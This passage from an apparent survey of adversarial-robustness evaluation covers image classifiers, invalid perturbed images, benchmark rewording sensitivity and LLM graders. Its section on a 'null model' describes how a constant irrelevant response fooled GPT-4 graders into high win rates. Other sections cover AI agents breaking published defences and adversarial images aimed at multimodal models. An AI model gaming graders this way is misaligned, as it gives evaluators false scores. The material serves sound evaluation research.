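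Durgule also recorded what happened at each of PGD's 20 steps, which standard evaluation ignores. The average loss rose in much the same way for both networks, and Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust. The results for gradient direction are more useful. The less robust network had the steadier gradient direction at the start of the attack, when the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network that collapsed at 0.2 and only 0.20 for the one that stayed robust. With one small network design and one data set, this is only a counterexample, but it is a reason not to treat steady gradient directions as evidence of robustness.

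### Planted training examples

Robust accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so it gives little information about a model's weakest points. Jung and Szyller look for these points with "canaries", the deliberately mislabelled training images from their experiments on certificates.

In one experiment, researchers mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, called canaries, and trained networks with three kinds of adversarial training. They then tried to change the canaries whose wrong labels a network had learned so that it gave the right answer. With standard adversarial training, this recovery attack succeeded on 91.10% of the learned canaries, and on 61.13% when changes were limited to 4/255. An ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. The network's robust accuracy on the test set was 51.31%, close to the 49.43%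 of a network trained without canaries. The three training methods had similar robust accuracies, between about 50% and 53%, but their canary recovery rates ranged from 64% to 91%.

The gap between 37% and 91% is much less surprising than it looks, because the ordinary attack pushes a correct answer to a wrong class, while the recovery attack pushes a wrong answer back to the right class, producing a hypocritical example. The canaries were also chosen for being close to a decision boundary. A fairer comparison is with Tao and colleagues, who could hide about 81% of a similar network's ordinary test errors at the same budget. The audit shows that errors learned from bad labels are easy to hide, but it isn't strong evidence that correct answers are more fragile than they appear in standard tests. The audit also requires retraining the model, so an outside evaluator can't run it on a finished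 one.

### Can AI agents do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences they studied. An AI agent could avoid this limitation by reading the code and writing a new attack for each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and on 24 tidier versions written for a self-study course. They gave each agent the code and 1,000 images, and counted a defence as broken if the agent cut the defence's accuracy by more than half.

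In March 2025, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It had to complete four steps in order:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Get a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Many of the failures were ordinary software problems. The agent couldn't get 20 of the defences to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. On the tidier code, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences. But when an agent got a misleading gradient, it never found the kind of fix that Athalye and colleagues had used.

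These numbers are well out of date. Since early 2025, AI agents have become far better at long software tasks, which were the main obstacle here. Even then, the attacks cost only between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so developers now have little reason to publish a defence without first having an agent try to break it. A successful attack is easy to check by running the model on the altered images, but a failed attack by an agent is no stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack by a person.

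### What official texts ask for

Official texts call for robustness but don't specify which test to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is voluntary and sets no minimum score. It is useful for writing a threat model because it classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify an attack, a norm or a perturbation budget.

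These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Until there are detailed standards, a provider could nominally meet such a requirement by testing with a weak attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against using off-the-shelf attacks for regulatory purposes without first checking that they work.

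### The minimum a robustness report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether a better attack is likely to exist. At a minimum, a report should include:

- **The model:** the exact version tested, with every filter, detector or random step that is part of the defence, and preferably the code and weights.
- **The threat model:** the norm, the budget, and what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can predict any random choices.
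- **The test images:** how many there were, how the evaluators chose them, and the model's clean accuracy on the same images.
- **The attacks:** the software and version, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the accuracy left when an image counts as robust only if every attack fails.
- **The adaptive attack:** which part of the defence it targeted, what else the evaluators tried, and who carried it out.
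- **Other budgets:** robust accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it close to zero.

A report should state its main result as an upper limit. For example, it might state that a network classifies 93% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and at most 66% when an attacker with full access can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It could add that AutoAttack alone reduced accuracy to 70%, and that an attack designed for the network's input filter reduced it by another four points.

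## Does a perturbed test image keep its correct label?

A robustness test marks the model's answer on an altered image against the original label, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Checking this would mean asking people to relabel every altered image, so evaluators almost never do it. The assumption usually holds for small budgets. When it fails, the score can be wrong in either direction:

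| | Model still answers "frog" | Model now answers "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| People still see a frog | right, counted as right | wrong, counted as an error |
| People now see a truck | wrong, counted as right | right, counted as an error |

An altered image may also show nothing recognisable, in which case no answer is right.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stuck just above 70% when clean accuracy was close to 100%. They first tested whether researchers simply hadn't used enough computation. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Then they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's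 loss from its size and its training data. For perfectly realistic training images, their main formula for the loss under attack was

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but the 0.48 remains. The team converted loss to accuracy with a fitted line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a ceiling of about 90%.

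That ceiling depends on the formula and the quality of the images. With images from the team's best generator, the constant rises to about 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%. A second formula, which also covers the worst generator, has a constant of 0.52 for perfect images, which gives a ceiling of about 87%.

The predictions worked well over short distances. They implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The team's best network set the 2024 record of 73.71%. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated images, some of them repeats, with one real image for every seven generated ones.

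Reaching human performance, which the team put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. That would occupy 25,000 data-centre graphics processors for about 3,000 years and is some 700 million times the computation used for the best network. Under the formula, the network would have trillions of parameters and train on tens of trillions of images. The exact figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far and assumes that training methods don't improve. The current record of about 75% is too close to 73.71% to test the prediction.

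### Three people and 2,629 images

A ceiling below 100% could also mean that some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, sorted the altered images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three researchers then did the same for the unaltered versions.

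On average, the people got about 64% of the altered images right, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The team called an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, such as "dog" for a horse that had come to look like one. The others were too unclear to classify.

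The paper says that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the altered images, but that figure is the average human error rate. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. All of them are among the network's errors, because the team examined only those. Without them, the network gets 7,371 of 9,273 images right, or 79.5%. If 10% of the images were invalid, the corrected score would be 73.71/90, or about 82%. Either way, most of the network's errors are real. Invalid images account for 7.3 of its 26.3 points of error. The average person would score 96.5% on the remaining images.

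These corrections rely on three raters who belonged to the team and knew the study's purpose. The attack can't have caused all of their mistakes. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so they must have got more than a tenth of the originals wrong too. Three or four of the 9.5 points of human error would therefore have occurred without the attack. One reason is that the 2,629 images include about 630 that the network misclassified before the attack, and many of those are probably hard for people as well.

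People often disagree with CIFAR-10's labels even on ordinary images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes labels that crowd workers gave the unaltered training images. Picking one worker's answer at random for each image gives a wrong label 17% to 18% of the time. A study of whether perturbed images keep their correct labels therefore needs several raters per image and a comparison with the originals.

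The corrected score doesn't depend much on the count, though. It would be 76.8% with 400 invalid images and 81.9% with 1,000. The larger problem is that the team removed images only from the network's errors, which can only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 "correct" answers may be wrong, because the attack may have changed what the picture shows without changing the network's answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the ceiling their scaling law predicts. This agreement is weak support for either number, because the predicted ceiling changes by several points with the choice of formula, and the human result comes from images made to fool one particular network.

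### Is there other evidence of invalid images?

A larger repeat of this study is hard to find. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where it showed the sea. The defended model had made the same mistakes. This is only an anecdote about two images that the defence's designer selected.

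The same note describes a simpler way that invalid images can arise. Other researchers had reported breaking this defence almost completely, but each round of their attack started from the image altered in the previous round, and the limit of 8/255 applied to each round separately. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the mistake. Evaluators can catch this error by computing the largest change in any pixel value between each altered image and its original.

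An image can keep its correct label even after a conspicuous change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns and were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level, while several models did much worse.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model's new answer can be right even if the attack hasn't changed what the picture shows. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports that crowd workers accepted 22% of the networks' answers on attacked photographs. The evaluator would have counted all of those answers as errors.

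### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite error, in which a model is too insensitive to changes in the input. Their "invariance" examples are images perturbed within the perturbation budget so that the true class changes but the model's answer does not. Standard tests still count that answer as correct.

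They worked with MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. To alter a digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and the team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

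With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the correct label of 21 of 100 digits. An ordinary network gave the new label for a third of those 21, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it for none of them. With changes of up to 0.4, the program changed the correct label of 37% of the digits, and the person with the image editor changed it for 88%.

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 digits the program had altered within this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The certificate was valid, but the network should have changed its answer for many of these digits.

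Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because they are too uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, is generally a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8, but it works fairly well on MNIST's neat, centred digits. Changing pixel values by 0.4 hardly affects this count, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network that relies on such a pattern can achieve high clean and robust accuracy.

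In these experiments, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made a network do worse than an undefended one. Shifting and rotating the training images helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of example when a network trains on both at once. The paper used human labels because the earlier program didn't determine the new labels correctly.

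A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The MNIST result doesn't apply directly to the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit. A change of 0.4 per pixel is 102 of the 255 brightness levels, and a change of 0.5 could turn any image a uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and they warn that defences designed for changes of 32/255 may already be too insensitive.

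Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 might not be desirable. If attacks within this budget can make hundreds of test images look like something else to people, a model that scores 100% must still be assigning those images their original labels. A model that classified them as people do would score closer to 90%.

A model's prediction can stay the same even when an image changes far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned a photograph of a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier, while an ImageNet network continued to classify it as a goose with high confidence. Their method moves the image towards the target picture only in directions that leave the network's confidence almost unchanged.

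In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested people on images like these. A CIFAR-10 network correctly classified all the images altered at an ℓ2 distance of 16, about nine times the largest distance possible under an 8/255 limit. Five people correctly classified only 8% of them, compared with 85% of the originals. An adversarially trained network was as insensitive to the changes as an ordinary one. The human sample is tiny, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

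### How strongly do small changes sway people?

Adversarial changes to a picture can affect people too, though people are much harder to fool than networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the pictures by up to 32/255 to fool ten networks at once. As a control, they added the same changes upside down, which kept the amount of distortion the same but hardly affected the networks.

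The adversarial changes caused more mistakes than the control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who appear to analyse the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In a version of the experiment with cats and dogs and no time limit, people were wrong 13.5% of the time with the adversarial changes and 8.9% of the time with the control.

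Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with smaller changes, each with nearly 400 people. Participants looked at two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With changes of 2/255, they chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that the team hadn't used to make the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is statistically reliable but very small. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16/255, so these changes rarely made a label wrong.

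The effect is much larger when the changes come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*) showed altered ImageNet photographs to people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class, whereas changes of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people. When the team aimed for a particular wrong class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

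A budget of 30 corresponds to an average change of about 20 levels per pixel value, so this experiment doesn't show that the standard ImageNet test, with its limit of 4 levels, produces invalid images. But it suggests why Bartoldson and colleagues found so many invalid images on CIFAR-10. Fooling a robust network seems to require changing features that people also use, whereas an attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues found, however, that robust networks still classify many images differently from people.

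Perturbed images that no longer match their labels are probably a bigger problem for the models at the top of the leaderboard, and may become more common as models improve. Evaluators also have to count these images again for each model, because attacking a different model produces different images.

Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to adversarial images in similar ways. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between the two fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw. This is consistent with the results for robust networks, since changes made to fool ordinary networks also had little effect on people in the other studies.

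### Comparison with ordinary label errors

Test labels can also be wrong before anyone attacks the images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten popular data sets. They used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

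| Test data | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |

The average over all ten data sets was at least 3.3%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the model didn't flag.

On CIFAR-10, the 727 invalid images outnumber the 54 ordinary label errors by about 13 to one. Most workers agreed on a different class for only 18 of the 54. Ordinary errors can shift a CIFAR-10 score by about half a point at most, while invalid images may have lowered the best network's robust accuracy by nearly six points. On ImageNet, ordinary errors are common, and no comparable count of invalid images is available.

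Ordinary label errors are the same for every model, so they distort comparisons less than you might expect from how many there are. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But larger models were more likely to reproduce the label errors, and if these errors had been moderately more common, some smaller models would have ranked ahead of larger ones on the corrected labels. Invalid perturbed images differ from model to model, so they could affect rankings even when all the original labels are correct.

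Evaluators could use the same kind of crowd check on attacked images. They would need to sample from all the attacked images, including those the model gets right, and mix in the originals for comparison. If 7% of a sample of 1,000 attacked images were invalid, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points. If five people labelled both versions of each image and spent five seconds on each label, the work would take about 14 hours in total.

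## What happens to these problems when the model under test is a language model?

A large language model's test set, usually called a benchmark, is a list of questions, most often with recorded answers. A benchmark score rests on the same three assumptions as a CIFAR-10 score: the questions are representative, the answers are correct, and the model is independent of both. Small changes to the input can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. But most methods for finding, limiting and ruling out such changes in images depend on a norm, and text has no useful equivalent.

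### Rewording instead of a norm

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those vectors, but a slightly shifted vector usually doesn't match any token. The smallest possible edit is therefore a whole character, and even that can change the right answer, as when "5 apples" becomes "6 apples" in a math problem, while a complete rewrite of the problem may not change the answer.

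Researchers therefore limit edits by meaning. They replace the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with a set V(q), which contains every version of the question q that still has the same answer a. These versions include paraphrases and questions with typos, extra spaces or reordered answer options. Nobody can list the whole set, so evaluators test a sample, and accuracy on the worst sampled version is again only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Someone also has to decide whether each edited question still has the same answer, which may be as hard as answering it.

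Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is an exception, because an evaluator can test every possible order. Four options have only 24 orders, and reordering them doesn't change which one is correct unless an option refers to others, such as "both A and B". The evaluator can count a question as robust only if the model answers correctly in all 24 orders. For a model without randomness, this is as good as a certificate of robustness to reordering. Ten options have 3.6 million orders, so the evaluator has to go back to testing a sample.

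Changing the layout of the answer options can change how models rank. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Flaw or Artifact?* where labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on a set of school science questions.

### How far do scores move?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of edits to well-known benchmarks: introducing typos and spacing errors, padding the question with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, adding context such as a persona, and paraphrasing the question. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy within each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

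| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Newer models have since replaced the two commercial ones. Picking the worst edit in each group also exaggerates the drops a little, because some edits will do badly by chance. Still, the edits seem to have kept the questions intact, since model graders and human experts checked samples and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

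Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right under half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance of a right-or-wrong result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance from wording is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or about 24% of the total. The measured share was above about 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed without any edit to the question.

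A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because it counts even one swap between neighbours, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines had a larger effect, lowering the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Rankings look much steadier in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions and five model-written paraphrases of each. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, and on average they gave more than one answer across the different wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. But the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark, where 1 means identical order.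 This is compatible with the *Brittlebench* results, because the 34 models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points rarely altered their order, and paraphrasing was among the mildest edits in *Brittlebench*.

The lower scores might also reflect dependence on the test set, since a model trained on the original questions could do better on the exact wording it memorized. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which fits this explanation, but the correlation wasn't significant with only six benchmarks.

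### The best and worst wording

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each problem about 20 times and computed two scores. Worst-case accuracy counts a problem as correct only if the model gets the original and every rewording right, and best-case accuracy counts it if the model gets any of them right. These correspond to accuracy after adversarial and hypocritical changes to images. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best. Rewording could therefore make the model fail 59% of the problems it had originally solved and solve 88% of those it had originally failed.

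Across eight open-weight models and three benchmarks, the gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy over rewordings averaged 74.7 points. Much of that gap comes from the number of attempts. If each of 20 rewordings independently broke 5% of the right answers, 64% of them would fail at least once. Random guessing among four options would get 99.7% of questions right at least once in 20 tries, so best-case accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark is almost meaningless.

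Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because those models lose many more points than they gain. But a model that is 95% accurate can gain only five points. In the worst case, the strongest model on GSM8K lost 60% of its correct answers, while the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 94%.

Some rewordings, which only a language model checked, may also have changed the problem. Replacing the models that wrote, checked and graded the rewordings cut the share of problems that went from right to wrong from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The most damaging edit turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the printed example, the original states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, while the rewording asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information, and the grader marked this wrong. If the rewording left out the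 number, Phi-4 was right, and the edit was the textual equivalent of an invalid adversarial image.

In such studies, each team writes its own edits. *perturber* (2026) notes that small differences between implementations make published robustness figures hard to compare, and therefore offers a shared catalogue of 68 edits.

### Is the model wrong, or the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for an exact phrase can mark a correct answer wrong because the model worded it differently. Other programs ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the answers with conventional programs and with another language model that compared each answer with the recorded one.

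For Gemma-2 on the science questions, conventional scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90% across versions of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using a model as grader reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. It also raised the average rank correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models. A carefully written program for grading maths answers, which recognises equivalent expressions, did about as well as the model grader.

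This is strong evidence that bad scoring can make models look fragile, but some fragility remains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation for the four models was only 0.50 even with a model grader. When people checked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, they found that for 27% of the questions, at least one version of the instructions changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. An average can stay steady while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. The experiment varied only the instructions, not the questions, so it doesn't rule out the losses from typos.

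### Graders have decision boundaries too

Many questions have no single correct answer that a program can check against, so benchmark developers often ask another language model to rate a response or choose the better of two. This grader is a classifier whose input includes the tested model's response, and small changes to that response or to the grading instructions can change its decision.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how the wording of instructions affected 25 graders. They gave each grader the same item under two wordings and also repeated one wording exactly, to separate the effect of wording from the grader's own randomness. When the grader Claude Haiku rated how well summaries held together, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time under reworded ones.

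The average drop was 18.1 points for rating summaries on a five-point scale, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Once the team allowed for similarities between graders from the same developer, only the first two drops clearly exceeded its two-point threshold. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the 18.1 points to 7.4, so the wide scale causes much of that drop. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point. Such changes may not shift a benchmark score much if they go in both directions, but they matter when an evaluator relies on individual verdicts.

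A test of graders can have design faults of its own. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, partly because the better response always came first, so a grader that answered "A" every time would have looked perfect. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

Changes to the response also matter. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four graders on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Blank lines, extra spaces and indentation often caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Most of these tests used only ten items, so a single verdict could move a result by ten points. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that even graders that give consistent verdicts when asked again can change their verdicts if someone argues with them afterwards. This matters only for benchmarks that allow such a conversation.

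### The constant response that won 86.5% of comparisons

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, deliberately fooled automatic graders with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 grader compares each response with one from a reference model, the null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, against 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.96.

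The effect is like that of a hypocritical example, but altering test images requires access to the evaluator's files. Here the developer only has to submit responses, as every developer does, and doesn't need to see the test questions, which Zheng and colleagues assumed were secret. Hashing the questions wouldn't detect the cheating, because the developer doesn't change them.

Two simple countermeasures also failed. One kept the exact grading instructions secret and published only reworded versions, and the other filtered out text to which a language model assigned low probability. But a person who read even a few of the responses would have noticed that they had nothing to do with the questions, though a cheat that also answered them would be harder to notice.

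The GPT-4 grader dates from November 2023, and much more capable models now do this work. Evaluators have also begun to test graders with repeated items, reworded instructions, swapped positions and responses deliberately changed from good to bad. Earlier validation mostly checked whether a grader agreed with people on average, which reveals little about how it handles inputs designed to mislead it. The newer tests mostly use harmless changes, so they don't show whether current graders would resist a deliberate attack. Grading against a recorded answer seems safer than asking which response is better. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, two graders gave nearly the same accuracies when given the recorded answer, but those experiments didn't include any attempts to cheat.

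### Has the field become harder to make progress in?

In the ICML paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They point out that researchers haven't solved even the "toy" problem of small image perturbations after a decade of work.

These problems are harder to define for language models because a successful attack used to mean a wrong class and now often means a "harmful" response, which has no formal definition. There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may write. Solutions are harder to find because automated searches over text are weak, and people still find worse failures. Without a clear limit on the attacker, developers also can't certify robustness or train against the worst allowed change. Evaluation is harder because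 graders make mistakes and developers update commercial models without announcing it, so two teams may test different models under the same name.

An attack that still fails with no size limit is one of the standard warning signs of a faulty test. Evaluators also lose this sign when the search is weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited automated attacks often fail on language models that people can make misbehave. An evaluator therefore learns less from a failed attack on a language model than from one on an image classifier.

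Rando and colleagues also write that "the notion of a held-out (IID) test set no longer really exists". IID means that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which may include many near-copies of the same passage. They rarely publish the full training data, so an outside evaluator often can't tell whether it included a test question or a discussion of its answer.

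This seems right about old public benchmarks but too strong as a general rule. An evaluator can write new questions after the developer has finalised the model, which makes the questions independent of it, just as fresh audit data is independent of a classifier. Drawing them from the right distribution is harder, because a general-purpose model has no single distribution of uses. According to the paper, examples collected afterwards often differ from the training data in ways that mislead studies of what a model has memorised. A score on new questions is therefore a valid estimate of performance on questions of that kind, but it doesn't establish how the model will do on everything else.

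The paper discusses four objections:

- Researchers may finally be working on real security problems, after years of studying a simplified one. Rando and colleagues accept that such work is useful when the harm is clear, but think that scientific progress needs narrower problems that people can measure.
- Preventing a behaviour everywhere may be easier than classifying every input correctly, because the right response doesn't depend on context. They reply that the same information can appear in many forms, so it is still hard to define what the model must never write.
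- Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They worry that complicated, secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
- Newer models are already harder to attack. They agree that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case.

The argument is weakest for questions with one checkable answer. An error on a maths problem is as clear as a misclassified image, and only the limit on allowed rewordings is vague. The argument is much stronger when the test measures harmfulness, because evaluators may disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

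A direct published reply is hard to find. The closest is the paper by Schwinn and colleagues, who independently reached a similar diagnosis at about the same time. They put more emphasis on remedies, such as measuring one type of harm at a time, using open models that others can retest, and agreeing on shared benchmarks.

### Models that read images

Many language models now accept images as well as text, which brings back continuous perturbations. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors that the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. Every step from pixels to answer has a gradient, so an attacker with the weights can again search within a small budget. For an image x, a question q and a recorded answer y, the attacker's problem is to

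maximise −log p(y | x + δ, q) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here p is the probability that the model writes y. Minimising the same quantity instead gives a hypocritical example. An attacker who doesn't know how the evaluator will word the question can average over many wordings, much as attackers average over many images to find a universal perturbation.

Language models that take images as input are probably still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many of them have used CLIP as their image encoder, and CLIP classified static as "a photo of a cat". JPEG compression also did little to protect AI agents from altered web pages once attackers accounted for it.

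With image inputs, evaluators can again bound perturbations with a norm and optimize them with gradients, but open-ended answers are no easier to grade. Two evaluators could use the same images and the same budget and still report different robust accuracies because their graders disagree. The weights of the strongest commercial models are also private, so outside evaluators have to use transfer attacks or large numbers of queries.
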